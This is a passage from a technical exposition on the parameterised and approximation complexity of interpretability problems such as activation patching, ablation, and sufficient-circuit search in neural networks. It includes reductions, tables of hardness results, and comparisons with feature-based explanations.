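| Neighbourhood neurons | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
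| Negation neurons | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Sum at the output neuron | 1 | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| Output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With b and d patched, the neighbourhood neuron for c receives 0 + 1 + 0, and its bias of −2 brings the sum to −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The other four neighbourhood neurons also drop to 0 because b and d form a dominating set. The output neuron's sum is then exactly 0, so this proof, too, needs the strict step for the output to change to that of y. Patching a and c, which do not form a dominating set, would leave the neighbourhood neuron for e active because e is joined to neither.

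The same argument holds for any graph with a dominating set of at most k vertices. Patching the vertex neurons in that set gives every neighbourhood neuron at least one input of 0, so they all output 0. The negation neurons then all output 1, and the output neuron computes n − (n − 1) = 1.

Conversely, suppose that patching at most k hidden neurons changes the output to 1. Every negation neuron must then output 1. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that the patched neurons are the vertex neurons of a dominating set, but the patch might also contain neighbourhood or negation neurons. As in the ablation proof, swapping each of these for the corresponding vertex neuron gives a patch that is no larger and still changes the output to 1. Each neighbourhood must then contain a patched vertex, so the patched vertices form a dominating set.

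The local problem is therefore NP-hard, even when X contains a single input. Checking a proposed patch takes one run on y and one patched run for each input in X, so the problem is also in NP and hence NP-complete.

### W[2]-hardness and the size of the biases

Dominating Set is W[2]-complete when parameterised by k, and the reduction leaves k unchanged, so patching is W[2]-hard when parameterised by patch size. A reduction from Clique would have proved only W[1]-hardness. Two layers of the network resemble the two layers of large gates used to define W[2]. Any one of arbitrarily many vertex neurons can switch off a given neighbourhood neuron, and the output changes only if all the neighbourhood neurons are off.

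Adolfi and colleagues list patching as W[2]-hard and ablation as only W[1]-hard, but ablation is also W[2]-hard. The listings differ because of the graph problems they chose for their proofs.

They state that the problem is W[2]-hard when parameterised by depth, number of outputs, largest weight, largest bias and patch size together. Four of these are constant or equal to k, but they are wrong that the largest bias depends only on k. The output neuron's bias is −(n − 1), whose magnitude grows with the graph even if k stays at 2.

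A simpler network fixes the proof. It has a single input neuron, with x = 0 and y = 1, and each vertex has a vertex neuron that copies the input. Each vertex also has a check neuron with bias 1, which receives input with weight −1 from the vertex neurons of that vertex and its neighbours. The output neuron has bias 1 and receives input with weight −1 from every check neuron.

On x, every check neuron outputs 1 and the output neuron computes 1 − n, so the output is 0. On y, the vertex neurons set all the checks to 0 and the output is 1. Patching sets a vertex neuron to 1, and the checks for that vertex and its neighbours then output 0. The output becomes 1 only if every check is 0, so the patched vertices must again form a dominating set. For the path, patching b and d sets all five checks to 0, but patching a and c leaves the check for e at 1, so the output neuron computes 1 − 1 = 0.

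| Quantity | Network of Adolfi and colleagues | Simpler network |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 5 | 4 |
| Input neurons | n | 1 |
| Output neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Largest weight, ignoring the sign | 1 | 1 |
| Largest bias, ignoring the sign | n − 1 | 1 |
| Size of the patch | k | k |

The stated result is therefore correct, and it can include the number of input neurons, which Adolfi and colleagues leave out. **Patching is W[2]-hard for depth, inputs, outputs, largest weight, largest bias and patch size taken together.**

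### One patch for every input

In the global version, the patch has to produce the output of y on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues place this problem in Σp2 and state that it is NP-hard, and W[2]-hard for the same parameters as the local problem.

The proof changes the network so that the vertex neurons output 1 on every input, but that includes y. Patching them therefore has no effect, so the network always outputs 0 and every patch counts as a solution for every graph.

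The original network works without the change. Patching a dominating set to 0 switches off all the neighbourhood neurons whatever the other vertex neurons do, so the patch succeeds on every input. Conversely, a patch that succeeds on every input also succeeds on the input of 1s, so the local proof applies. The simpler network gives the W[2]-hardness in the same way. Its only inputs are 0 and 1, and when the input is 1, patching has no effect because y is also 1.

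Like global ablation, global patching is coNP-hard even for k = 1. Take a DNF formula and an input y that makes one of its terms true. Build two copies of the network for the formula that share only their input neurons, and let the output neuron compute the AND of their results. Patching a single hidden neuron affects only one copy. It can fix that copy's result at 1, but the other copy still computes the formula. Patching one neuron can therefore make the output 1 on every input exactly when the formula is a tautology. So the global problem is not in NP unless NP equals coNP, and with k as the parameter it is not in XP unless P equals NP.

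The local problem is in XP because a search can try every set of at most k hidden neurons. For N hidden neurons, there are at most (N + 1)^k such sets, and each needs one patched run per input in X. With 300 hidden neurons, 100 inputs and k = 3, the search needs about 450 million runs, which take seven and a half minutes at a million runs per second. With k = 10, it would take more than four million years at the same speed.

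Any improvement in the exponent would also improve the exponent for Dominating Set, because the simpler network has only 2n hidden neurons and the same k. The reduction from Clique to sufficient circuits does not preserve the exponent in this way.

### What researchers patch and measure

According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), most methods for finding circuits build on activation patching. But these methods rarely solve the formal problem, and whether its hardness affects them depends on what they change.

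| Change to the local problem | Does the hardness proof carry over? |
|---|---|
| A minimum graded score replaces the exact output | yes |
| An average over inputs replaces success on every input | yes |
| Components receive scores one at a time | no, this takes polynomial time |
| Whole layers, or windows of adjacent layers, replace sets of neurons | no, there are few candidates |
| Edges replace neurons | yes |
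| Complete paths replace neurons | no, the question is unsettled |
| Attention heads replace neurons | unsettled |
| Learned features replace neurons | yes for arbitrary features, unsettled for sparse ones |

Averaging makes no difference to the proof because the proof needs only one input x, and the average over one input is the result on that input.

A typical experiment patches one component at a time. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) gave language models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", and patched the model's internal state at the last word, one layer at a time. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, a patch at layer 22 from a prompt with a smaller number always changed the answer. A patch from a prompt with the same number but with "dog" and "cat" swapped in the rule never did. The state at layer 22 therefore encodes whether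 the condition holds, not which word to output. At layer 23, the pattern was reversed.

Such an experiment needs one patched run per layer and prompt. In general, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes, patching each of k components on n inputs takes on the order of nk runs. That can require a lot of compute, which *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) gives as a reason against exhaustive, fine-grained patching in large models. But the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of components, because the experiment doesn't involve searching for groups of them. The same is true when researchers use patching to check an explanation they already have, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

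*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) patches groups of layers, but only windows of two or four adjacent layers. A 34-layer model has 33 windows of two and 31 of four, so trying all 64 is easy.

**Graded scores.** A language model gives each possible next word a raw score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers often measure the difference between the logits of two answers, such as "Anna" and "Tom". Zhang and Nanda recommend this measure partly because the probability of the right answer can overlook components that hurt performance. The usual normalised form is

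R = (patched − x) / (y − x),

where each term is the logit difference in the run concerned. R is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it moves the difference all the way to its value on y.

In the network for the path, the output neuron's sum before the step can serve as the logit difference. It is −4 on x and 1 on y. Patching b alone raises it to −1, so R is 3/5. If a patch contains only vertex neurons, R in this network is the fraction of vertices that are patched or have a patched neighbour. Finding k neurons with R = 1 is therefore as hard as before.

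A researcher may be content with R of at least 0.5. Patching one neuron achieves this for the path, but the relaxed problem is still W[2]-hard, which can be proved with a different network. This network replaces the output neuron of the simpler network with 2k + 1 hidden copies, and its final score is the sum of their outputs. Each copy outputs 1 only if every check outputs 0. If the graph has a dominating set of at most k vertices, patching the neurons for those vertices switches on all the copies, so R is 1. If no such set exists, k patches can raise the score only if they are applied directly to copies, so R is at most k/(2k + 1), which is less than 0.5. With more copies, the same proof works for any fixed threshold above 0.

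Graded scores make single patches more informative. In the path, b, c and d each score 3/5, whereas with a binary output, patching any single vertex neuron has no effect. But the scores don't show which neurons work well together. Patching b and d recovers everything, while patching b and c recovers only 4/5, because their effects overlap on the neighbourhoods of b and c, and neither reaches e.

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of patches, and it treats the effect of a group as the sum of its members' effects. Under that assumption, finding the best k components is easy because they are the k with the highest scores. The method is fast. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two forward runs and one backward run give the scores for all of a model's edges. They also warn that the scores may miss interactions between components,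 which make the formal problem hard.

Interactions can be strong in real models. In Gemma-3-12B, Thavarasa and Sukumar patched all the attention heads in layers 32 to 43 and recovered only 0.09 of the logit difference. Patching just ten of those heads, chosen one after another for their effect, recovered 0.58. (Patching an entire hidden layer always works, but here the MLPs and the information that bypasses the heads stayed unpatched.) Someone who discards a large group of heads because patching it has almost no effect may therefore miss the ones that matter.

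The answer can also depend on the direction of patching. Zhang and Nanda restore a behaviour by patching from the intact prompt into the altered one, while Barez and colleagues define patching as the reverse, which disrupts the behaviour. The formal problem covers both, since either input can be called y. In the path network, changing the output from 0 to 1 takes two patched neurons, but changing it from 1 to 0 takes only one, because patching a single neighbourhood neuron with its value from x lowers the sum at the output to 4 − 4 = 0.

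Path patching replaces the value that one component sends to another, instead of everything the component sends. Barez and colleagues define it for single edges. The reduction for patching neurons also works for edges, because each vertex neuron in the first network has only one incoming edge, and patching that edge has the same effect as patching the neuron. Patching any later edge affects only one neighbourhood, so we can instead patch the edge into that neighbourhood's own vertex neuron. Finding at most k edges that give the output of y when patched is therefore also W[2]-hard.

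*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) developed the method for units that are complete paths from input to output. The proof fails for these units. Each path passes through only one neighbourhood neuron, so changing the output always takes n paths, one for each vertex, whatever the graph looks like. Another construction might still prove the problem hard.

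The hardness result applies most directly to searches over individual neurons, which researchers still carry out. The candidates in *Weight Patching* (2026) include single MLP neurons and attention heads. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) searches for sets of at most 50 neurons, but ablates them instead of patching them. Its search keeps several promising sets at each step. It reached a faithfulness score of 0.95 on 15 of 16 prompts, with a median of 12 neurons, but it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest sufficient set.

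The networks in the proof have no attention heads, so the proof doesn't cover searches over heads. It could probably be adapted to a transformer with one head per vertex and an MLP for the checks, since a head that always attends to the same word can copy a number. Adolfi and colleagues don't give such a proof, and it would have to deal with the way transformers rescale activations between layers. In practice, the number of heads matters more. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form fewer than half a million sets of three but about 8 × 10^14 sets of ten.

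Learned features are meant to be easier to understand than neurons. Barez and colleagues describe Circuit Tracer, a method that replaces a model's MLPs with a trained approximation whose units tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. Formally, such a unit is much like a neuron, because it adds up weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is large enough, so the problem is just as hard for arbitrary networks of features. Trained features, however, are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input, whereas the reduction requires every vertex neuron to be active on one of the two inputs. A limit on the number of active features might make the search easier, but whether it does is not known from the existing proof. A patch found among features also needs testing in the original model, because the replacement only approximates it.

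## Which parameters make the problems tractable

The networks in the hardness proofs are shallow, and some have only one input and small weights, but all of them get wider as the graph grows. The obvious parameter to limit is therefore the total number of neurons. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the sufficient circuit, ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuit problems are all tractable in this parameter, in both their local and global versions. This helps very little with real networks, so other parameters are needed.

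### Trying every subset

The algorithm exhaustively searches all 2^N subsets of the network's N neurons. In a local problem, it tests each subset with one run per given input. In a global problem, it needs a run for every possible input, but the input neurons are among the N, so there are at most 2^N inputs. For necessary circuits, it compares each candidate set with each possible circuit, up to 4^N pairs. All these numbers depend only on N, as FPT requires.

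The same algorithms work when depth and width are both parameters, since together they limit the number of neurons. Adolfi and colleagues state this for every problem except patching, but the same reasoning applies there.

| Neurons to choose from | Subsets | Time at a million runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 10^6 | 1 second |
| 30 | about 10^9 | 18 minutes |
| 40 | about 10^12 | 13 days |
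| 60 | about 10^18 | 36,000 years |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 4 × 10^16 years |

If a search has to check every subset of neurons, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only ten more neurons in the same time. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons in its MLPs alone, and the number of their subsets has more than 11,000 digits.

The definition of FPT is very easy to meet here, because fixing N also limits the number of connections. An instance can therefore grow only through the digits of its weights and biases. The theorem guarantees little more than that the search doesn't slow down much when those numbers get longer.

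For global problems, even this guarantee depends on counting the input neurons. Subset Sum is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the positive integers in a list add up to exactly T. Suppose a network has one input for each integer, and let s be the sum of the integers whose inputs are 1. One hidden neuron computes max(0, s − T), another computes max(0, T − s), and a third always outputs 1. The output neuron subtracts the first two from the third, so the network outputs 1 exactly when s equals T. The circuit with no hidden neurons always outputs 0, so it is a global sufficient circuit exactly when no choice of integers adds up to T. The global problem is therefore coNP-hard even for networks with three hidden neurons.

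### Filling in the table

Because tractability survives adding parameters and hardness survives dropping them, each result covers many other sets of parameters. The local sufficient circuit problem shows how many. Its fourteen parameters form 16,383 nonempty sets:

- 4,095 sets contain neither the network's width nor its total size, and the problem is W[1]-hard for all of them.
- 8,192 sets contain the network's total size, and the problem is in FPT for all of them.
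- 2,048 sets contain the network's depth and width but not its total size, and the problem is in FPT for these too.
- The other 2,048 sets contain the network's width but neither its depth nor its total size.

Half of the sets in the last group also include the circuit size, u, and for these the problem is in FPT. A neuron can affect the output only through a chain of circuit neurons with one neuron in every later layer. So in a circuit of at most u neurons, only neurons in the last u layers can matter, and their number is at most u times the width. This leaves 1,024 sets undecided, including the set that contains only width.

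The table below combines the theorems of Adolfi and colleagues with the corrected and simplified networks from earlier sections. "Solution size" means the size of the circuit or of the set of neurons to change. The last row is for circuit robustness, the problem of deciding whether an output stays the same when any small set of neurons is removed.

| Problem | Total neurons, or depth with width | Depth, outputs, weights, biases and solution size together | Number of inputs | Width alone |
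|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | FPT | W-hard | W-hard | open |
| Ablation | FPT | W-hard | W-hard | NP-hard at width 4 |
| Clamping | FPT | W-hard | W-hard | NP-hard at width 4 |
| Patching | FPT | W-hard | W-hard | in XP; FPT open |
| Necessary circuit | FPT | W-hard | W-hard | open |
| Robustness | FPT | coW-hard | coW-hard | coNP-hard at width 4 |

Adolfi and colleagues don't list the number of inputs as a parameter for clamping, but it belongs in the table because ablation is hard even with a single input, and clamping to 0 amounts to ablation.

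### Narrow networks

Adolfi and colleagues do not prove a theorem about width alone for any of the circuit problems. For ablation and clamping, another reduction from Subset Sum, this time using a deep network at most four neurons wide, shows that both problems remain NP-hard even when width is bounded.

Suppose the list has n numbers, whose total is more than T. The network ignores its input, and its neurons form a few lanes that run from layer to layer:

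- **Items.** Each of the first n hidden layers has an item neuron, which always outputs one of the numbers.
- **Sum.** A neuron in every layer carries the running total and adds the item from the layer before.
- **Flag.** A neuron in every layer carries a 1 from the input neuron towards the output.
- **Tests.** After the last item come n + 1 tests. Each has one neuron for max(0, sum − T) and one for max(0, T − sum), and the next flag neuron subtracts both from the flag.

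The flag is still 1 at the output only if the sum passes every test. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 8, the sum is 14, so the first test subtracts 6 from the flag and the network outputs 0. Removing the item neuron for 6 lowers the sum to 8, and the output becomes 1.

Removing other neurons doesn't help. Removing a sum neuron resets the total to 0, which has the same effect as removing all the earlier items. Removing a flag neuron keeps the flag at 0. Removing a test neuron can disable only one test, so n removals leave at least one of the n + 1 tests intact. The flag survives that test only if some of the numbers add up to T.

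Some set of at most n removals changes the output exactly when the Subset Sum instance has a solution. Ablation is therefore NP-complete at width 4, so with width as the parameter it isn't in XP unless P equals NP. The same holds for clamping to 0. Since the network ignores its input, the global versions are also NP-hard at width 4.

Patching is easier in narrow networks because patching a whole hidden layer always works. If k is at least the width of the narrowest hidden layer, the answer is "yes". Otherwise k is smaller than the width, and trying every set of at most k neurons takes polynomial time for any fixed width, so the local problem is in XP. The global problem is also in XP, because a network of width w has at most w input neurons and so at most 2^w inputs to check.

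The Subset Sum network doesn't establish how hard it is to find sufficient circuits, because it outputs 0 and a circuit with no hidden neurons does the same. Even in a version that outputs 1, a small circuit could leave out the test neurons, which only lower the flag.

### Circuit robustness

Ablation studies can miss neurons that matter when two groups of neurons can each produce the same behaviour, because removing either group alone leaves the behaviour unchanged. Circuit robustness measures this redundancy. Given a network, an input, a set H of neurons and a number k, the problem is to decide whether the output stays the same no matter which set of at most k neurons is removed from H.

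For example, let H contain all the hidden neurons in the network for the sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d}, from the discussion of necessary circuits. Removing any one of them leaves the output unchanged, because at least one set neuron remains with all its inputs. Removing both b and c changes the output. The answer is therefore "yes" for k = 1 and "no" for k = 2.

The words "at most" matter in the definition because testing only sets of exactly k neurons could miss a smaller set whose removal changes the output. In the seven-neuron network with inhibition, for example, removing p alone changes the output, but removing p, q and s together does not.

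If H contains every neuron that ablation may remove, robustness is the ablation problem with "yes" and "no" swapped, because a network is robust exactly when no set of at most k neurons changes its output when removed. Ablation is NP-complete, so local robustness is coNP-complete. A set of neurons whose removal changes the output is a short proof of a "no" answer, but a "yes" answer is a claim about every set of at most k neurons.

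The parameterised result carries over from ablation to robustness in the same way. The class coW[1] contains the problems of W[1] with the yes and no answers swapped. A problem and its swapped version take the same time to solve, so a coW[1]-hard problem is in FPT only if FPT equals W[1]. Adolfi and colleagues prove that robustness is coW[1]-hard for depth, inputs, outputs, largest weight, largest bias and k together. Ablation is in fact W[2]-hard for these parameters, so robustness is coW[2]-hard.

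Adolfi and colleagues place global robustness, where the output must survive on every input, in the class Πp2, which is Σp2 with the yes and no answers swapped. But the problem is in the lower class coNP, because "for every small set of neurons and every input" is a single "for all", and one set together with one input is enough to refute it. They also prove that global robustness is coNP-hard, so it is coNP-complete.

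The size of H is a useful parameter. To answer the local question, the algorithm removes each subset of H with at most k neurons and runs the network once per subset. If H has 20 neurons, it has 1,048,576 subsets, and testing them all takes about a second at a million runs per second. For k = 3, there are only 1,350 nonempty subsets to test. Adolfi and colleagues bound the number of subsets by |H| times |H| to the power |H|, which is about 2 × 10^27 for 20 neurons. This bound is enough to prove that the problem is in FPT, but it greatly overstates the algorithm's running time.

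The size of the rest of the network affects only how long each run takes. A researcher with a large model and 20 suspected backup neurons can therefore get an exact answer, which none of the other parameters so far makes possible. The same search solves ablation, clamping and patching when the neurons to change must come from H. However, robustness with respect to H gives no information about backups outside H.

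Adolfi and colleagues say in their discussion that the algorithm covers both versions, but their table of results lists the global version as open when |H| is the only parameter. The table is right. The proof in their appendix relies on testing each subset on every input, so it needs the number of input neurons as a second parameter. With 20 neurons in H and 10 input neurons, this takes up to 2^30 runs, or 18 minutes at a million runs per second. Doubling the input neurons to 20 raises the maximum to 2^40 runs, or 13 days.

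For the open entry, global robustness is coNP-hard even when H has one neuron, so |H| alone cannot put it in FPT, or even in XP, unless P equals NP. The proof uses a network that computes a logical formula, with an output neuron that computes the AND of the formula's value and a neuron h that always outputs 1. H contains only h. The intact network computes the formula, and without h it always outputs 0. Removing h therefore leaves the output unchanged on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, and deciding this is coNP-complete.

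### Lessons from explanations by input features

Researchers have tried more parameters when studying explanations of single decisions than when studying circuits. One of the main concepts in the research on single decisions is the sufficient reason, a set of input features whose values determine the output whatever values the other features take. For example, an applicant's income and existing debt are a sufficient reason for a bank's model to reject the application if no change to the other answers could alter the decision.

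Barceló and colleagues prove that deciding whether a sufficient reason of at most k features exists is Σp2-complete for MLPs, NP-complete for their generalisation of decision trees, and solvable in polynomial time for a single neuron with a step output. Adolfi and colleagues show that even with one hidden layer, the problem is NP-hard, and W[1]-hard when parameterised by depth, number of outputs, largest weight, largest bias and k together.

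Their network is the one from the clamping proof, except that the vertex neurons pass on their inputs, which are all 1. Suppose the features in the explanation are k of the vertices. In the worst case, all other inputs are 0, and the output is still 1 only if all m = k(k − 1)/2 edges between the chosen vertices exist. A sufficient reason of k features is therefore a clique. As before, the reduction must handle graphs with fewer than m edges separately.

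The problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) when the parameter is the number of input features. With 20 binary features, the algorithm can run the network on all 2^20 possible inputs in about a second, store the outputs, and look them up instead of running the network again. A loan application may well have only 20 features, but an image has far more. Since a network's width is at least its number of input features, the problem is also FPT when the parameter is width alone.

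For circuits, by contrast, the problem remains just as hard with a single input neuron. Having few inputs limits the number of possible feature explanations because these are chosen from the inputs. Circuits are chosen from the neurons, so the corresponding parameter is the number of neurons that the search may choose from, such as |H|.

Ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models by a vote, show that a parameter can help with one kind of model and not with another. Bassan and colleagues compare ensembles of decision trees with ensembles of linear models. Their results include these:

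| Question about one decision | One tree | Many trees | One linear model | Many linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest change that alters the decision? | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Σp2-complete | polynomial | Σp2-complete |

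Bassan and colleagues find several kinds of explanation in polynomial time for ensembles with a small number of trees. For linear models, an ensemble of just two is enough to make all the questions they study intractable. Making the individual models smaller doesn't help, because the questions stay hard for ensembles of many models of constant size.

For the first two questions, the difference comes from the number of combinations of leaves. Each input leads to one leaf in each tree, so three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations, and an algorithm can check them all. A hundred trees with three leaves each have up to 3^100 combinations, or about 5 × 10^47. Checking every combination takes time m^t for t trees with m leaves each, which shows that the problems are in XP but not that they are in FPT. Limiting the number of trees does not make the smallest sufficient reason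 tractable, because finding it is NP-complete even for one tree.

Two linear models can encode Subset Sum in the same way as the two test neurons above. One model accepts if the chosen numbers add up to at least T, and the other accepts if they add up to at most T. An ensemble that requires both to accept does so only when the sum is exactly T. The difficulty already arises with two models, so limiting the number of models in the ensemble cannot remove it.

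*The Parameterized Complexity of Finding Concise Local Explanations* (Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider, 2023) considers structural parameters as well as the size of the explanation. One is rank-width, which is low when a graph splits repeatedly into parts with only a few different patterns of connection between them. By contrast, nearly all the parameters in the table for circuits measure size, and only depth and width describe how the neurons connect.

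### Parameters worth trying for circuits

Finding a sufficient circuit for one input is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) when the parameters are circuit size together with fan-in, the number of nonzero weights that lead into a neuron. The algorithm works backwards from the output neuron, choosing which of each neuron's sources to include. It can ignore neurons with no path to the output inside the circuit, because they cannot affect it.

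Suppose there is one output neuron, no neuron has more than five nonzero incoming weights, and the circuit may have ten hidden neurons. These ten and the output neuron have at most 55 incoming connections in total, and each hidden neuron is added to the circuit by following one of them. There are about 2.9 × 10^10 ways to choose ten connections out of 55, and testing them all takes roughly eight hours at a million runs per second. Circuits with fewer hidden neurons add only a fraction of this. The number is the same for a network of a thousand neurons as for one of a billion, whereas simple search has to try 1.4 × 10^18 sets of ten among only 300 neurons.

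The hardness proof doesn't apply when the maximum fan-in is bounded, because the output neuron in the proof's network receives a connection from every edge neuron. The average fan-in in that network is about three, so a low average isn't enough to make the problem tractable.

Ablation, by contrast, stays W[2]-hard for k even if every fan-in is at most 2. In the reduction from Dominating Set, trees of two-input AND gates can replace the large gates, with identity gates to fill up the layers. Removing a neuron inside such a tree achieves no more than removing a suitable vertex neuron, so the reduction still works, although the network is no longer shallow. Limiting depth as well makes the problem tractable, but only because few neurons can then reach the output.

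In an ordinary trained MLP, almost every weight is nonzero, so the fan-in of a neuron is usually the width of the previous layer. Researchers have trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, and these would be a good place to measure the largest fan-in. They would also have to measure circuit size, since a sparser network may need more neurons for the same task. Setting small weights to zero in an ordinary network is not a substitute, because a circuit found in the resulting network might fail in the original.

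Another candidate is **width together with the number of values an activation can take**. The Subset Sum network needs only four neurons per layer because its running total can take an enormous number of values. Suppose instead that each neuron can take only v values, whichever other neurons are missing. An algorithm can then work through the network layer by layer. For each possible combination of activations in a layer, it records the smallest number of neurons kept so far that produces that combination, then tries every subset of neurons in the next layer. Each layer takes about v^w · 2^w steps for width w, so the total grows linearly with depth.

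With on-off neurons, ten per layer and 100 layers, this method takes about 10^8 steps, while the network has 2^1000 subsets of neurons. But the number of steps grows quickly with both the number of values per neuron and the width of the layers. With 256 values per neuron, as in a network with 8-bit activations, a layer of ten neurons already has 2^80 possible combinations. Layers in current language models have thousands of neurons, so using the number of activation values as a parameter would help only for networks with very narrow layers.

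The number of neurons that are active on the given input, A, is easier to measure. Inactive neurons contribute 0, so removing them all changes nothing, and the active neurons together with any inactive input and output neurons form a sufficient circuit. A single run of the network therefore gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit. Trying all 2^A subsets of the active neurons finds the smallest circuit among them, but an even smaller one may use neurons that are normally inactive because others inhibit them. Exhaustive searches in small trained networks could measure how often that happens. If it is rare, the difficulty of the search in a large model depends on how many neurons a typical input activates, since trying every subset is feasible for about 20 neurons but not for thousands.

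## Approximate answers and weaker goals

When no parameter is small enough for an exact search, a researcher may accept a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest one. Some NP-hard problems become easy when the solution can be somewhat larger than optimal. In Vertex Cover, for example, a fast method repeatedly picks an uncovered edge and adds both its endpoints to the cover. Every cover contains at least one endpoint of each picked edge, so the result is at most twice the smallest size. Fast methods cannot in general give such guarantees for circuits, and progress comes from pursuing weaker goals than finding a small circuit.

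### Three kinds of closeness

Suppose the smallest solution has s neurons. An algorithm can come close to it in three senses:

- **Within a fixed distance:** it returns at most s + d neurons, where d is the same for every network.
- **Within a fixed factor:** it returns at most c · s neurons, where c is the same for every network.
- **Arbitrarily close:** for every ε above 0, some polynomial-time algorithm returns at most (1 + ε) · s neurons, although it may get much slower as ε shrinks. Such a family of algorithms is a polynomial-time approximation scheme, or PTAS.

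An algorithm that is always within distance d is also within a factor of 1 + d, because s is at least 1. A PTAS also gives a fixed factor. A proof that rules out every fixed factor therefore also rules out every fixed distance and a PTAS.

Adolfi and colleagues prove these limits:

| Problem | What no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | a size arbitrarily close to the smallest | P = NP |
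| Necessary circuit | any fixed factor | P = NP |
| Ablation, clamping, patching | any fixed factor | FPT = W[1] |
| Robustness | any fixed distance | P = NP |

For robustness, the task is to find the largest k such that the output stays the same whenever at most k neurons are removed. The paper's summary table lists approximating robustness as an open problem, but the appendix contains the proof.

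### Nearly smallest sufficient circuits

The proof for sufficient circuits uses a reduction from Vertex Cover. The input is 1, and the network has five layers:

| Layer | Neurons | What they compute | Output on input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | one | the input value | 1 |
| Vertices | one for each vertex | NOT of the input | 0 |
| Edge ANDs | one for each edge | AND of the vertex neurons at its two ends | 0 |
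| Edge NOTs | one for each edge | NOT of the edge's AND neuron | 1 |
| Output | one | AND of all the edge NOTs | 1 |

The graph from the introduction, with the triangle A, B, C and the extra edge from C to D, gives a network of 14 neurons. According to the proof, a sufficient circuit must contain all eight edge neurons, and each edge AND must receive a connection from at least one of its two vertex neurons, so the vertices in the circuit cover every edge. A and C form a smallest cover, so the smallest circuit has 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 neurons.

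But a sufficient circuit does not have to include the vertex neurons. An edge NOT has bias 1, so it outputs 1 even without input. The input neuron, the four edge NOTs and the output neuron therefore form a sufficient circuit of six neurons, since the output neuron computes 4 − 3 = 1. The same construction works for every graph, whatever the size of its smallest cover.

The reduction also requires every neuron in the circuit to lie on a path of nonzero connections from the input to the output. The NOT neuron for each edge then needs that edge's AND neuron, which in turn needs a vertex neuron. So if a graph has |E| edges and its smallest vertex cover has k vertices, the smallest circuit has 2|E| + k + 2 neurons.

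A circuit with e more neurons than the smallest one then gives a cover with at most e more vertices than the smallest cover. This alone doesn't rule out a PTAS, because the edge neurons can make up almost the whole circuit. If one vertex is joined to 10,000 others, the smallest cover has one vertex and the smallest circuit has 20,003 neurons. A circuit within 1% of that size may have 200 extra neurons, so the cover it gives may have 201 vertices instead of one.

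The proof therefore starts from graphs in which no vertex has more than a fixed number of neighbours. If that number is four, each vertex covers at most four edges, so |E| is at most 4k and the circuit has at most 8k + k + 2 neurons, which is at most 11k. So a 1% error in the circuit's size means an error of at most 11% in the cover's size. A PTAS for circuits would give a PTAS for Vertex Cover on such graphs, and no such scheme exists unless P equals NP.

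For the global problem, the circuit must also output 0 on input 0, as the network does. A circuit built from a cover may fail to, because every edge's AND neuron may lack one of its two vertex neurons. Adolfi and colleagues add an edge to the graph and attach so many new vertices to each of its ends that any small cover must include both. The AND neuron for that edge then works properly on input 0. This version also needs the path condition, because a circuit could otherwise keep one edge's AND neuron and its two vertex neurons, drop all the other AND and vertex neurons, and still be correct on both inputs.

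### Any fixed factor

A hardness proof based on the Vertex Cover network cannot rule out approximation within a factor of 2. If every vertex has at least one edge, the whole network has at most 4|E| + 2 neurons, and every circuit that meets the path condition has more than 2|E| + 2. The whole network is therefore within a factor of 2 of the smallest such circuit.

A network built from a 3-SAT formula rules out approximation within any fixed factor, and does so without the path condition. For each variable x, one neuron copies the input, which is always 1. In the next layer, one neuron copies this value to represent x, and another negates it to represent not-x. The x neuron is on when the variable's neuron is present, and the not-x neuron is on when it is absent, so the two are never both on.

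A signal that starts at 1 then passes through the clauses one after another. Each clause has three gates, one per literal, and each gate computes

max(0, signal + M · literal − M),

where M is larger than the signal can ever become. The gate passes the signal on if the literal is 1 and blocks it if the literal is 0. The sum of the three gates is the signal for the next clause. The signal gets through all the clauses only if each one has a true literal, and biases alone can never create it.

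The network also has R neurons that copy the input and feed an AND gate. The output neuron adds the AND gate's output to the final signal, so the whole network outputs 1. If some assignment satisfies the formula, a circuit can leave out both the neurons for the false variables and the R copies. If no assignment does, the final signal does not arrive, so the circuit must contain all R copies.

For example, if the part for the formula has 1,000 neurons, we can set R to a million. The smallest circuit then has either at most 1,000 neurons or at least a million. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 500 would return at most 500,000 neurons in the first case, so its output would reveal whether the formula is satisfiable. R can be any polynomial in the size of the formula, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed factor unless P equals NP. The proof also covers global circuits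 if the input neuron ignores its input.

### Approximate ablation, clamping and patching

The reductions from Dominating Set, described earlier for ablation, clamping and patching, preserve solution sizes exactly, so an algorithm that approximates any of these circuit problems within a fixed factor could also be used to approximate Dominating Set within that factor. Adolfi and colleagues cite a theorem by Chen and Lin (2019) that no such algorithm exists for Dominating Set unless FPT equals W[1].

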